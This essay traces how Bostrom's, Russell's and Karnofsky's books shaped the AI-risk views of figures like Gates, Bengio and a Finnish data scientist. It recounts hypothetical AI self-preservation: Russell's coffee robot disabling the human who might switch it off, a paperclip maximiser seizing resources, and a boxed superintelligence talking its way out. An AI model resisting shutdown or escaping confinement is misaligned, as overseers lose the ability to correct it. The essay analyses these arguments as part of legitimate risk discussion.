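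Hogarth thought Bostrom argued "convincingly" that human-level machines might rapidly improve themselves. He called a point about competition terrifying. Bostrom discusses a scheme in which machines with safe values build a machine only slightly more intelligent than themselves, so that they can still test whether its values are safe. Repeating this many times might lead safely to superintelligence, but a company or country racing to get there first would be unlikely to bother.

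The example he found hilarious is about a goal that looks harmless because it has a limit. A machine has to make 1,000 paperclips, and quickly does so. But it can't rule out a tiny chance that it miscounted and made only 999, so it takes over all the resources in the known universe to check. The serious point is that asking for only a few paperclips doesn't protect you from a machine that tries to be as sure as possible that it has made them.

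Hogarth was also struck by Bostrom's comparison between people and horses. The United States had 26 million horses in 1915 but 2 million by the early 1950s, after cars and tractors had replaced them. The number of horses later recovered to 10 million as people grew rich enough to keep them for leisure. The comparison suggests that humans could also lose their economic usefulness, which a reader could find alarming without accepting any of the steps in the argument about hostile goals.

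Hogarth ended by calling the book "very stimulating" and recommending it. He didn't say whether he had changed his mind or what he had thought before. If he ever credited the book with convincing him, the notes could confirm which steps had impressed him, but not that he had once doubted them.

A much later reader accepted some of the argument but had no patience with the people who spread it. The reviewer in *Book Review* (2026) quotes Bostrom's hope that a network of astute and altruistic donors would shape the field early on, and considers that suggestion already dead. The reviewer describes effective altruism as "hopelessly compromised" and calls rationalism a cult, but still finds it "hard to argue with the philosophy". Trust in the group can't explain this reaction. However, the reviewer accepts a mild conclusion, that society should have protective systems in place now, as with any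 other technology, whether or not superintelligence ever arrives. Someone could agree with that and think Bostrom is wrong about nearly everything else.

### What Musk, Altman and Gates said

People recommend books that changed their thinking, but also books that express their existing opinions well. It is rarely possible to tell which kind a book was for someone without some evidence of what they thought before reading it.

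Elon Musk endorsed the book in two Twitter posts on 3 August 2014, which Pasick (2014) reproduced in *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes*. In the first, Musk called the book worth reading and AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes." In the second, he hoped that humans were "not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence", but said it was increasingly probable that they were. (A boot loader is a small program that starts a computer's main software and is then no longer needed.) He did not say that he had changed his mind, or mention any step in the book's argument.

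The claim that the book changed Musk's mind came from other people. Entrepreneur's *Artificial Intelligence Has Elon Musk Deeply Concerned* said, "Clearly, the book had a deep impact", and cited his second post as proof. The description of Real Vision's filmed interview with Bostrom, *Super-Intelligent Machines* (2018), went further, crediting Bostrom's vision of future AI with leading both Musk and Gates to conclude that superintelligence was the biggest issue facing humanity.

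Musk had expressed the same worry before the book came out. In a CNBC interview, he said he had invested in the AI companies DeepMind and Vicarious to keep an eye on the technology, not to make money. He thought there was "potentially a dangerous outcome there", according to the transcript in *Elon Musk interested in AI safety*. An article from the following day by Weiss (2014), in *Elon Musk*, dates the interview to 17 June 2014 and Google's purchase of DeepMind to that January.

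According to Fortune (2017), this worry drove Musk to invest in DeepMind, so he would have been concerned by January 2014 at the latest. But the evidence for his motive is what he said in June, after the sale, so June is the safer date. Musk could conceivably have seen an advance copy by then. Newcomb (2014), in *What Elon Musk Says Could Be More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons*, reported that he had read the book before its American release. An advance copy is much less likely to explain an investment he made before January.

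James Barrat's *Our Final Invention*, which argues that superhuman AI could threaten human existence, also deserves some of the credit for whatever Musk came to believe that summer. The Christian Science Monitor's *Will the machines take over* notes that he recommended it as well as *Superintelligence*.

Sam Altman endorsed *Superintelligence* in 2015, the year he co-founded OpenAI. In a blog post, *Machine intelligence, part 1*, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity." In a two-sentence aside, he called the book the best thing he had seen on the topic and well worth a read.

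Altman's own argument is close to Bostrom's, including the subgoals that most goals share and the chance that progress will look slow and then suddenly "go vertical". But he credits his time as a student in the Stanford AI lab for one important point, that programs often achieve their objectives in unpredicted ways. He had planned to write only the second post, about what to do, and added the first after readers of his drafts showed him that he needed it. By then he evidently took the danger for granted. He doesn't say how long he had done so or what he thought before.

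Bill Gates said more than either of them, and over a longer period. On 29 March 2015, Robin Li, the head of the Chinese technology company Baidu, interviewed him and Musk at the Boao Forum in China. Gates said he took the risk just as seriously as Musk did and would "highly recommend" the book, according to CSER's *Bill Gates and Elon Musk on the "Huge Challenge" of Artificial Intelligence*. *Bill Gates and Elon Musk Discuss Superintelligence and More* (2015) recounts that he also stressed how quickly machines might go from human to superhuman ability. The physicist Max Tegmark was delighted, and in *Gates & Musk discuss AI* (2015) he quoted Gates asking of people who dismissed the concern, "How can they not see what a huge challenge this is?"

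Gates had taken a similar position two months earlier. In an interview from 21 January, quoted in *Bill Gates*, he said that the problem of strong AI whose goals conflict with human ones was worth study and time. He placed himself closer to "the Elon Musk, Bill Joy camp" than to Google's, though he did not want anyone to stop or slow down. Joy, a computer scientist, had published a famous warning about intelligent machines and other technologies in 2000, so Gates had at least one much older source for the idea. A week after the interview, Gates briefly mentioned AI while answering questions on Reddit. Emerj describes that mention as the tipping point for press attention to his concerns.

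The January interview shows only that Gates was worried before he publicly recommended Bostrom. He may already have read the book by then, since it had been on sale for about six months.

In June 2016 Gates recommended it again, this time alongside *The Master Algorithm*, Pedro Domingos's introduction to machine learning, as one of two books for getting up to speed on AI. He called AI "the most exciting thing going on", according to the World Economic Forum's *These are the 2 books we should all read to understand AI* (2016). His enthusiasm suggests that the book had not mainly frightened him.

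Gates made his clearest claim of influence in a 2023 essay, *The Age of AI Has Begun*. In the passage that the forum post *GatesNotes* reproduces, he says that three books have "shaped my own thinking" about AI's risks: *Superintelligence*, Tegmark's *Life 3.0* and Jeff Hawkins's *A Thousand Brains*. He adds that he doesn't agree with everything the three writers say, and that they don't agree with each other. Hawkins, for example, largely rejects the idea that intelligent machines would threaten humanity's existence. Gates doesn't say how each book shaped his thinking, and a book like Hawkins's could have made him less worried. He also thought that the AI breakthroughs of the preceding months had not made the problem of control more urgent.

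In July 2023 Gates wrote that the future of AI was neither as grim as some people think nor as rosy as others do, as Fortune (2023) reported. Musk, an early signatory of an open letter calling for a six-month pause on more powerful systems, had already said in response to an earlier Gates essay that Gates's understanding of AI was limited and always had been. Eight years after they appeared together at Boao, the book's two most famous endorsers disagreed about what to do.

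Gates has since become more worried. In an August 2026 memo, described in Axios' *Bill Gates sounds the alarm on an AI transition* (2026), he warns about lost jobs, cyber and biological risks, and systems that humans could struggle to control. Axios summarises his concern as AI advancing faster than governments and society are preparing for it. This is a judgement about recent events, made more than a decade after he first recommended Bostrom.

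## Human Compatible: a more credible author and readers who still hesitated

People who build AI systems could dismiss *Superintelligence* as the work of an outsider because Bostrom is a philosopher. *Human Compatible*, published on 8 October 2019, was harder to dismiss that way. Its author, Stuart Russell, is a computer science professor at the University of California, Berkeley, who wrote the leading textbook on AI. If a lack of credible authors had kept technical readers from worrying, this book should have convinced them. Two such readers, Hyvärinen and the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, left unusually good records of their reactions. Both thought well of the book but did not change course after reading it.

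### Machines that are unsure what people want

Russell objects to what he calls the standard model of AI, in which designers give a machine a fixed objective and the machine pursues it as well as it can. Around the time the book came out, he defended this view online against Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador. They had just published an article arguing that intelligence does not bring a drive to dominate.

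Russell answered with a toy example, preserved in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. A robot gets a reward only for fetching coffee. A human might switch it off first, with probability p, but the robot has a button that switches off the human. If the coffee is worth 1, the robot can expect:

- 1 − p if it leaves the human alone
- 1 if it presses the button

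The robot presses the button no matter how small p is, even though it has no hatred or survival instinct. This is the simplest form of Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis.

Zador objected that attacking people is risky because they may retaliate. In the example, this adds a penalty, c, for pressing the button, and the robot presses it only when p is greater than c. That protects people from a weak robot, but a more capable one could make c very small. LeCun objected that nobody would be stupid enough to leave safeguards out of the objective, just as nobody builds cars without brakes. He added that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier. Russell thought this proved his point, since Facebook had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people and had to replace it afterwards. LeCun expected people to keep correcting such mistakes as they appeared,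 while Russell worried about machines capable enough to prevent the correction.

Russell proposes building machines that aim to satisfy people's preferences but are uncertain what those preferences are, and so treat what people say and do as evidence. Scott Alexander, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, gives an example in his review on Slate Star Codex. A robot told to make paperclips starts turning its owner's dog into paperclips, and the owner lunges for the off switch. A robot with a fixed objective would have reason to stop her, but Russell's robot takes the lunge as evidence that it has misunderstood what she wants and lets her switch it off.

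A small calculation shows why the robot would do this without a special rule. Suppose it estimates that a plan has an 80 per cent chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 20 per cent chance of being worth −30. Going ahead regardless has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2. If the owner can tell which case she is in and switches the robot off in the bad one, the expected value is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, so the robot does better by letting her control the switch.

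The advantage disappears once the robot is sure that the plan is good. Alex Turner, who had spent two summers working at Russell's research centre, raised this problem on his blog, TurnTrout, after reading the book. A machine might learn all it could about a person's preferences and then have no reason to accept correction. That might be fine if it had learned them perfectly, but Turner thought the approach needed many components to be right enough. For example, the machine would have to identify the person it was learning from and allow for her mistakes.

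Alexander illustrates another gap with someone who values paperclips at 80 cents on weekends and 12 cents on weekdays. A robot that had never considered that the value might depend on the day could not learn this, but one that considered every possibility would learn only what the person wanted at one particular minute in one particular room. Russell admitted that no working system solved this.

Turner has since added a warning to his post. He now thinks rewards shape a system's behaviour during training without necessarily becoming its goal. If so, the coffee example describes an ideal planner, and a trained system might behave differently.

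Turner accepted Russell's account of the problem but doubted his proposed solution. He still called the book "a key tool for outreach" because one of the most distinguished AI researchers had written it.

### The book as an artifact

Alexander makes the same point more bluntly, calling *Human Compatible* "important as an artifact", proof that top scientists now considered AI safety worth writing books about. A book can serve as such proof even for people who never read it. *Superintelligence* had filled that role before, but it was five years older and its author was a philosophy professor.

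Alexander also thought the book's contents made the danger sound normal. He could imagine his mother nodding along, partly because a famous professor had written it. Russell begins with social media, biased algorithms and self-driving cars, where systems already do what people specified rather than what they wanted, and then argues that more capable systems will have the same problem. This approach made Alexander nervous because he thought some present-day alarms, such as those about faked videos, were overblown and might later damage the field's credibility.

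Russell also asks readers to accept less than Bostrom does. In Alexander's summary, Russell claims only that machines will at some point become smarter than people if technology keeps advancing, and that maybe we should worry about this. He doesn't assume a very fast takeoff. Someone who credits Russell with convincing them may therefore have come to believe something rather different from someone who credits Bostrom.

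The plainest claim of conversion comes from Judea Pearl, a Turing Award winner known for his work on probability and causation. He wrote that *Human Compatible* "made me a convert to Russell's concerns" in advance praise collected in *Human Compatible Out In Stores* (2019), the launch announcement from CHAI, Russell's centre. His next sentence contrasts Russell, a leading authority on AI, with "outside alarmists and futurists", so Pearl evidently gave weight to who was making the argument. That is reasonable, but advance praise is meant to sell books, and Pearl does not say which part of the argument changed his mind or what he had thought before.

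Russell's standing could also reassure people who already agreed with him. Nine days after the book's publication, Bill Hibbard (2019) wrote in *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"* that he was proud of how closely Russell's ideas resembled those in his own 2012 paper. He said the paper had won a prize from the Singularity Institute and then been largely forgotten, and he saw Russell's agreement as "a form of vindication".

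Russell himself could introduce a newcomer to AI risk. Lovelace (2021) writes in *Human compatible book review* that he first came across Russell in a Guardian podcast, and that *Human Compatible* was the first book he read on the subject. He gave it five out of five and said it had greatly improved his understanding, which is a smaller claim than Pearl's and easier to believe.

### Hyvärinen before the books

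Hyvärinen's 2022 account includes messages she sent to a group chat after finishing *Superintelligence* and *Human Compatible* in 2021. She translated them freely from Finnish, so they record her verdicts at the time but not her exact words.

Hyvärinen had accepted one part of the argument, that a superintelligence wouldn't stay in a box, before anyone tried to persuade her. At a role-playing convention in 2016, she played a terminally ill teenage hacker talking to a confined superintelligent AI. It promised to preserve her words forever, and she let it out. The organisers explained that they had based the game on the thought experiment in which Yudkowsky played an AI locked in a box. She thought the experiment rather useless, because she couldn't see why anyone would expect the AI to stay there. She also thought that, luckily, nobody would actually have to worry about it.

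She took a degree in mathematics and then a master's in computer science, specialising in algorithms and machine learning. In 2018 she became an AI developer at a large consulting company. Her professors had emphasised the risks of biased data, surveillance, weapons and lost jobs. She thought people who feared a doomsday AI did not understand that AI was all statistics and programming. She was particularly annoyed by an astronomer who put the chance of AI destroying humanity at "0–10%", because 0% and 10% are very different risks.

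That year a friend revived the effective altruism club at Hyvärinen's university. The first two people there to talk to her about AI risk had studied philosophy, and she spent an hour over lunch explaining to one of them how machine learning works. In 2019 the other asked whether she had read *Superintelligence* and recommended papers by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. She found the paper "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which seemed to her like a list of ordinary good practices that industry would have to follow anyway. She borrowed *Superintelligence* from the library, found it boring and soon gave up.

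At the next meeting she announced that she would worry about people misusing AI, for example in military drones, rather than about futuristic dangers. Nobody questioned this. She later admitted that she did nothing about drones either, and that one danger doesn't rule out another.

Growing fonder of effective altruism made it harder for her to ignore something that so many of its members took seriously. She later identified several ways she had avoided making up her mind. One was not finishing the book, which let her say that she wasn't qualified to have an opinion because its enthusiasts knew something she didn't.

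She also told herself that she could never work on the problem. An episode of the podcast from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours persuaded her that working on AI safety required a doctorate from a particular group at a top university. Another computer science student in the club took the same passage to mean that motivated people didn't need a doctorate.

For a while she decided that "AI" meant two different things. The AI she knew from work needed suitable data and could do only a few useful things, while the AI discussed in effective altruism seemed to need only more computing power. On this theory, her skills were irrelevant and she could leave the subject to others. Then she saw an advertisement for an AI safety boot camp that taught PyTorch, the sort of software she used every day.

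After that, she told herself other catastrophes were more likely, such as a deadly disease escaping from a laboratory. But she knew nothing about biology, and noticed that she found catastrophes plausible only in fields she didn't understand. She wondered whether biologists felt about pandemics the way she felt about AI.

By 2021 she was helping to run the Finnish effective altruism group, and one person told her that they now took AI risk less seriously because she knew about AI and didn't seem to think the risk was important. She was a data scientist, but she had not finished *Superintelligence*. She felt responsible for influencing them, and decided to read about AI risk until she either agreed that it was important or could say why she didn't.

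At about the same time, a friend who researched algorithms and did not belong to the movement asked her for reading suggestions. He read everything on her list, including *Superintelligence* and *Human Compatible*. Bostrom's book "seemed a bit nuts" to him, but Russell was "clearly not a madman". The friend could not tell why Russell thought AI risk was so important when the machine learning professor at their university did not. He decided that the subject was too weird and stayed out of it.

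Russell's reputation stopped him from dismissing the argument as nonsense, but it didn't settle the matter, because he knew of another professor who disagreed. When experts disagree, a reader who relies on them can't choose between them without a reason from the argument itself.

### Her notes on the two books

In 2021 Hyvärinen finished *Superintelligence* and reported that some of it was so weird that she now took AI risk "way less seriously". The book suggested that a machine could take its values from superintelligences built by aliens in other universes. The machine would approximate those superintelligences by simulating all of physics. This made it hard for her to take even the sensible parts seriously. She wondered whether Bill Gates and the others who recommended the book had read all of it.

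She did think Bostrom explained well why the obvious safety measures fail. But she found one sentence on MIRI's website more convincing than his whole book. In it, MIRI asked readers to consider that the future of civilisation may depend on writing code that works correctly the first time it runs for real. She wrote software for a living and knew how rarely that happens.

She read *Human Compatible* next and liked it much more. The technical parts seemed credible to her, and she said the equations were "actually math". Russell tied the risk to existing systems, such as online recommendation systems, and tried not to sound scary. He also explained what today's systems still lacked. She concluded that AI safety was "not some random nonsense" and that people could approach it meaningfully, but it still seemed to her very far from practical relevance with any method she knew.

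The book improved Hyvärinen's opinion of the field without making the danger seem close. It may even have helped keep the danger distant in her mind, because she already had a gut feeling that deep learning alone would not lead to human-level AI, and Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, agreed with her.

Her notes don't show how much Russell's standing influenced her. She praises the mathematics, the examples and the restraint, but doesn't mention his textbook or his job. She had also just read Bostrom, so she already knew the outline of the argument, and Bostrom's multiverse aliens had lowered her expectations.

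She then joined AGI Safety Fundamentals, an online course with hundreds of participants. She found the readings either trivially true or nothing like how real systems work. Eventually she realized she was playing a more confident version of herself, who knew the slang and talked about AI safety as something "we" should work on. After meetings she felt relieved that nobody had noticed. Her new opinions seemed to belong to this character and not to her.

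By this point she had plenty of reasons to want to believe. She had a relevant degree, admired people in the field, and could have joined friends in what felt like saving the world. She wrote that she would probably be better off if she could press a button and become convinced. That she remained unconvinced suggests that trust in a group is not enough to convince someone.

But she was also afraid of the opposite answer. If almost everyone in the movement was wrong about something this important, she might have to leave it, and she liked it. She asked her friends whether they would still want her around if she gave up on the question. After a few hours of discussion, they said they would.

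Her final view is hard to label. A popular online course from her university taught that a superintelligent machine would realise that people who ask for paperclips don't want the planet turned into a factory. She had once been inclined to accept this, but after her reading she could explain why it was wrong. A machine may understand what people want and still pursue something else. She also thought that building a safe AI must be harder than building a merely powerful one, and asked her friends why anyone believed it was possible at all. One of them took this to mean that she expected AI to destroy humanity within decades. She did not, because she had no idea how to get from the models she worked with to the machines in the books, and so could not say how likely any of it was.

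Of Carlsmith's premises, she largely accepted that alignment is hard but was not convinced that the systems he describes would exist any time soon. Neither book did much to settle that doubt. Bostrom assumed capabilities that she couldn't connect to her work, and Russell agreed that important pieces were missing. She made her notes before ChatGPT existed, so we can't learn from them whether a system she could use herself would have convinced her.

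### What her friends and three practitioners had read

Friends often answered Hyvärinen's questions with links to texts that had meant a lot to them. These texts rarely resolved her questions and sometimes left her less convinced. She wrote that it took her "way too long" to ask these friends what they had read before they were convinced.

The most common answer was roughly that they had always known AI was important and interesting. She concluded that reading a lot had not convinced anyone she knew. They had either always thought AI would matter or "found the arguments convincing right away".

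Those are two different histories, though both could produce the same answer. Someone who has always expected AI to matter and then reads about the danger is having an existing view confirmed. Someone who hears the argument once and accepts it immediately may have been converted by it, and could easily remember it later as something they had always known. People can also think AI is important and interesting without thinking it is dangerous. Hyvärinen herself thought it was important and interesting, and had made a career of it.

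She suspected that practical experience of machine learning might make people harder to convince, so she also questioned practitioners on the course. The three who replied had first heard of AI safety through 80,000 Hours or LessWrong, and all three named *Superintelligence*, which surprised her given the book's effect on her own opinion. She guessed that people who end up in the field must either like Bostrom's multiverse aliens or be able to ignore them because the rest seems credible.

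Their answers count against the idea that readers with technical experience can't be persuaded, though three people from a course on AI safety can't show how common such readers are. But the course's designer replied to her account that he found neither *Superintelligence* nor *Human Compatible* very persuasive. He thought that Bostrom said too little about machine learning to support such large claims, and that Russell spent only a couple of pages on the core of the problem.

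### Bengio read the book and carried on

Bengio is one of the researchers who kept working on neural networks when most of the field had given up on them. His own statements show much of how he went from the doubts that Brundage quoted in 2015 to praising *AI 2027* ten years later.

Bengio told Ford (2018), in *Architects of Intelligence*, that he was "not concerned" about a superintelligent machine that kept improving itself. He said the scenario was incompatible with how people then built AI and was "science fiction as far as I'm concerned". He thought it was fine for some people to study the question, but feared that it distracted from autonomous weapons, manipulative advertising and biased data. Ford let his interviewees revise their words before publication, so this was presumably Bengio's considered opinion.

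Bengio then read *Human Compatible* before it came out, as he describes in his 2023 essay *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. This is the first encounter with Russell's arguments the essay mentions, and it must have happened by early October 2019, because the launch announcement included his praise. He called the book "essential reading if you care about our future."

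Bengio describes the book's effect on him as much more modest than his endorsement suggests. He says it "increased my awareness" of a possible existential risk. He understood the argument about misalignment "intellectually", but had not absorbed what it meant emotionally for him and his career. He kept his basic belief that AI research was on a good course and would need only some adjustments, such as rules against discrimination and a ban on lethal autonomous weapons.

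This memory can be checked against the debate with LeCun, which The Next Web's *Why Facebook’s AI guru isn’t scared of killer robots* reported on 10 October 2019. Bengio asked LeCun to respond to Russell's coffee example, then tried to summarise both sides fairly. He said he liked Russell's idea of making machines uncertain about their objectives. He was not sure people could solve the alignment problem, but thought it reasonable to expect they would. He said it was not too early to start thinking about it, though such machines were "not for tomorrow".

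His view had moved some way from "science fiction" in little more than a year. The timing fits his recollection that the book raised his awareness, although by then he had also followed Russell's side of the online debate. He also said in 2019 that advanced AI was far away, a belief he later blamed for his inaction.

Bengio also says, in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, that he had been interested in the topic "for about a decade". If he meant the risk of catastrophe, this is hard to reconcile with what he told Ford. But he goes on to mention discrimination and the concentration of power, so he may have meant the harms of AI in general, which he did discuss in 2018.

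According to the 2023 essay, he held back mainly because human-level AI seemed decades or even centuries away. The systems in his laboratory were so incompetent that he found it hard to feel threatened by them. He expected society to gain a great deal from AI before any danger arrived, and thought nobody could design safety measures for future machines that would probably work quite differently from current ones. He felt good about his research and was "somehow looking the other way".

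Russell had tried in the book to answer the objection that human-level AI was far off. If astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, he wrote, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work. He also imagined, as a Time profile retells it, an alien civilisation emailing humanity to say that it would arrive in 30 to 50 years and getting an out-of-office reply. Bengio read the book and still waited. The asteroid comparison is a weaker answer to his other reason for waiting, because astronomers know what an asteroid is, while nobody in 2019 knew what human-level AI would look like.

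Bengio eventually changed his mind about the date. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, he first looked for its failures and found some. Over the next month or two he grew more and more impressed, because it had essentially mastered language, which neither he nor many others had expected. GPT-4 then showed clear progress at deliberate reasoning, an ability he had spent years trying to give neural networks. As far as he could tell, its makers had needed no new principle, only more computing power and more or better training.

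His own work led him to the same conclusion. For over two years he had been developing a training method that he thought might close the remaining gap in reasoning. If it worked, and greater scale was all that was needed beyond that, human-level AI could not be centuries away. He now estimated, with 90 per cent confidence, that it would take 5 to 20 years. He also took up an argument from Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of neural networks, that digital minds would quickly overtake human ones because they can share what they learn much faster than people, who transmit about 39 bits a second when they speak to each other.

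Time reports that Bengio's reaction to ChatGPT was "visceral" and that he needed all winter and much of the spring to adjust. He signed the open letter asking for a pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4. Then he started reading more about AI safety and concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable, a conclusion he calls critically important. He says he could not stop thinking about his 20-month-old grandchild.

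Most of this matches the fourth explanation, that advances in AI convinced people. But every AI researcher could use ChatGPT, and Bengio wrote the essay largely because so many of his colleagues still disagreed with him. Unlike some of them, he had a new training method of his own and had taken Russell's argument seriously for more than three years. The book may have mattered because it gave him a conclusion to draw once he thought human-level AI was near. His account is compatible with this, but he doesn't claim it, and he might have found the same argument when he began reading about safety in 2023.

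In the essay, he also gives a reason to distrust his earlier calm. He says researchers find it painful to consider that their life's work may be destructive, and tend to brush the thought aside or take comfort in reassuring arguments. Long timelines would have been one such argument. He adds that cognitive biases are probably still affecting his thinking, which is fair, since a person who has publicly changed sides also has a position to defend.

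Bengio later told Fortune (2026) about a time when he had "no notion of how we could fix the problem", and said this was roughly when he "started to understand" the possibility of catastrophe. He presumably meant 2023, since by his own account he had felt good about his work until then. The interview leaves out that he had, in some sense, understood Russell's argument years before.

His attitude to small probabilities has also changed. In 2019 he suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9 per cent chance of solving alignment, while Russell would not accept the remaining existential risk. He did not say which side he was on. He has since told Robert Wiblin, an interviewer for 80,000 Hours, that "even a 1% chance" of something going really badly wrong is unacceptable to him.

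## The Most Important Century: an author whose own change of mind is on record

Bengio put off acting on Russell's argument mainly because he thought human-level AI was far away. Holden Karnofsky's 2021 series, The Most Important Century, is largely about when such AI might arrive. Karnofsky is also an unusually good case to study because readers can check his later explanations of his change of mind against what he wrote at the time. In 2012 he wrote a long critique of the institute that was warning about AI, and he published his views at several points before and after it.

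### Why growth could speed up

Karnofsky begins with the world economy, which has grown by a few per cent a year for as long as anyone alive can remember. This growth can't last long by historical standards. In the interview *Holden Karnofsky on the most important century*, he said it was almost impossible to imagine the current rate lasting more than another 8,200 years. At 2 per cent a year, the economy would by then be about 10⁷⁰ times its present size, or more than one of today's world economies for every atom in the galaxy.

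Growth must therefore slow down, collapse, or speed up until it reaches some limit. Karnofsky thinks we live in a remarkable time in any of these cases. Even if people take 100,000 years to spread through the galaxy, we will have lived near the beginning. The same thought led the reader with the Goodreads log to expect extinction, but Karnofsky concludes that we should be ready for anything.

Karnofsky expects an acceleration because of a loop that he thinks drove most of economic history. More food supported more people, who had more ideas, which produced more food. In his illustration, eight people have one idea each, and each idea increases the food supply by half. Food for 8 people becomes food for 8 × 1.5⁸, or about 205, who then have 205 ideas.

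The loop broke a couple of hundred years ago, when rising wealth began to make people richer without making them more numerous. A simplified model shows why this matters. Let A be the level of technology, P the number of people having ideas, and k how much each person's ideas raise technology, as a proportion, each year:

dA/dt = kPA

If P stays fixed, technology grows at a steady percentage rate, roughly as it does now. If P rises in line with A, the equation becomes dA/dt = kA², and A reaches infinity in a finite time. Technology can't actually become infinite, so this means that growth accelerates until something outside the model stops it.

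AI could restore the loop by replacing the missing people. Karnofsky calls this kind of AI PASTA, a "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement". If a computer program could do everything a scientist or engineer does, its owners could spend the proceeds of its discoveries on running more copies, which would make more discoveries. Karnofsky's explosion, unlike Bostrom's, could happen even if the machines never improved themselves.

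The model could fail in at least two ways. First, ideas may get harder to find. The description of Clearer Thinking's *The most important century* (2025), a podcast interview with Karnofsky, includes the question of why output per researcher falls as fields mature. If k halves every time A doubles, growth stays steady instead of accelerating. Second, automation may be incomplete. If people still had to do a tenth of the work on every project at their old speed, research could go at most ten times as fast, however many machines did the rest. In Cold Takes' roadmap to the series, Karnofsky admits that he could have said more about how complete the automation needs to be, and about why the resulting civilisation would be as stable as he suggests.

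His argument about dates relies mainly on biological anchors, a method that compares the computing power used to train AI with estimates of what brains use. He wrote that in 2021 no AI model was even 1 per cent as big as a human brain, measured in computations. By the end of the century, he expected developers to be able to afford to train models of human-brain size on very difficult tasks, and perhaps even to match all the computation done by animal brains over the course of evolution. He put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10 per cent by 2036, about 50 per cent by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100.

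He thinks society can't count on adapting to AI as it goes along. In Cold Takes' *Call to Vigilance*, he asks convinced readers to take whatever actions seem clearly good today, learn about AI and related policy, and move their careers in a relevant direction when they get the chance, but he doesn't tell them to drop everything.

### A claim about speed more than about goals

Someone could accept all of this without believing that AI will ever turn against people. Karnofsky says it is "very unclear whether this would be a good or bad thing". He describes a possible galaxy of digital people, conscious minds running as software, who might live without disease or poverty but might also live under rulers nobody could remove. Another possibility is misaligned AI. A guest post in the series explains how it might come about, but the central argument about speed does not depend on that post.

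The series mainly supports one of Carlsmith's six premises, that sufficiently powerful systems will exist in the coming decades. It gives much less support to the claim that those systems would seek power. Someone who says the series convinced them may have come to believe only that enormous changes are near, which is different from believing in AI risk.

Karnofsky wrote about that danger more fully in a later series, *Implications of The Most Important Century*, where he said a key focus would be AI systems "disempowering humans entirely". According to the summary on Cold Takes, one of its main pieces argues that AIs would not need to be cleverer than humans to defeat them, because enough copies could exist to outnumber humans. A reader who credits "Karnofsky's blog" could mean either series.

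### What he wrote in 2010 and 2012

Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded the charity evaluator GiveWell in 2007 to look for proven ways of helping people, mostly in poor countries. Some of GiveWell's followers wanted to know whether they should donate to the Singularity Institute, later MIRI. Karnofsky answered briefly on 29 June 2010, in GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010). He believed there were "enormous risks and upsides" to AI and thought it a shame that so many people laughed off the subject, but he didn't consider the institute a strong opportunity to do good. He said his only knowledge came from reading LessWrong and Overcoming Bias and from talking to the institute's president, Michael Vassar.

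In the comments that August, he wrote that he valued future generations and thought that cutting the odds of a planet-wide catastrophe by 1 per cent would be worth a lot of investment. But he had not heard of a project he could expect to do this. He was also bothered that most arguments for focusing on existential risk would sound equally good whatever the facts about the world were. In January 2012, when a commenter asked whether he had changed his mind, he said he still endorsed his original post.

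The long critique followed on 11 May 2012, when he posted *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* on LessWrong. In it, Karnofsky (2012) made three main objections to the institute's case:

- Even if experts carefully designed an extremely powerful AI to share human values, he put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at over 90 per cent, because complex plans usually fail when nobody has tested them.
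- The institute had ignored the idea he had put to Tallinn in 2011, that advanced AI could be a tool, which only reports the best action, and not an agent, which carries it out. He thought most software was already a tool.
- The institute assumed a sudden jump to a machine that was better than humans at everything. Specialised AI might change the world so much beforehand that theories written in 2012 would be useless.

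None of these is a claim that AI is safe. On the first, he was more pessimistic than the people he was criticising, at least about AI agents. The last resembles his own later series, in which AI transforms the world by automating research. He also wrote that reducing the risk of global catastrophe was a "relatively high-potential cause" for philanthropists, and that GiveWell planned to look into it.

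By this time Karnofsky had read the vast majority of the Sequences, the texts that Tallinn and Muehlhauser credit. He enjoyed them and disagreed with very little, but said that would have been true before he read them too. He said they didn't have much bearing on his objections, and he still did not support the institute.

He also named in advance some things that could change his mind. He promised to read up to 50,000 words of official reply from the institute, and said he might think differently if it won more impressive endorsements or achieved more. He had seen Peter Thiel and Ray Kurzweil speak at its conferences, and said that clear public support from either of them for its specific arguments would shift his views somewhat.

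### His explanation in 2016

By September 2016, Karnofsky was helping to run Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, and had made AI risk one of its priorities. He explained why in a blog post, *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), and a much longer document, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years*. The other two issues were the value of the effective altruism community and how much to trust ideas that nobody can quickly test.

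He recalled first hearing about AI risk in 2007. He found it fascinating and could see the basic logic, but felt unqualified to judge. Most important to him, hardly anyone with relevant expertise endorsed the institute's views. He took this to mean that computer scientists had strong counterarguments and weren't bothering to state them. His best guess at those counterarguments was the difference between tools and agents.

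He began to doubt this theory after he moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more people who worked on AI. He got the impression that most of their colleagues were uninterested in the risks, or afraid of looking unserious, and had no particular reason for dismissing them. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* then produced what he called "the most dramatic update".

Karnofsky had skimmed *Superintelligence* before its release and thought its message was very similar to the institute's, though clearer and more careful. He expected AI researchers to ignore or pan it. Instead, public figures praised it, Stuart Russell agreed that there was a problem, and the criticisms Karnofsky saw did not seem compelling. None of the AI researchers he read used his argument about tools. Reports from a conference on AI safety in early 2015 convinced him that there were no hidden counterarguments.

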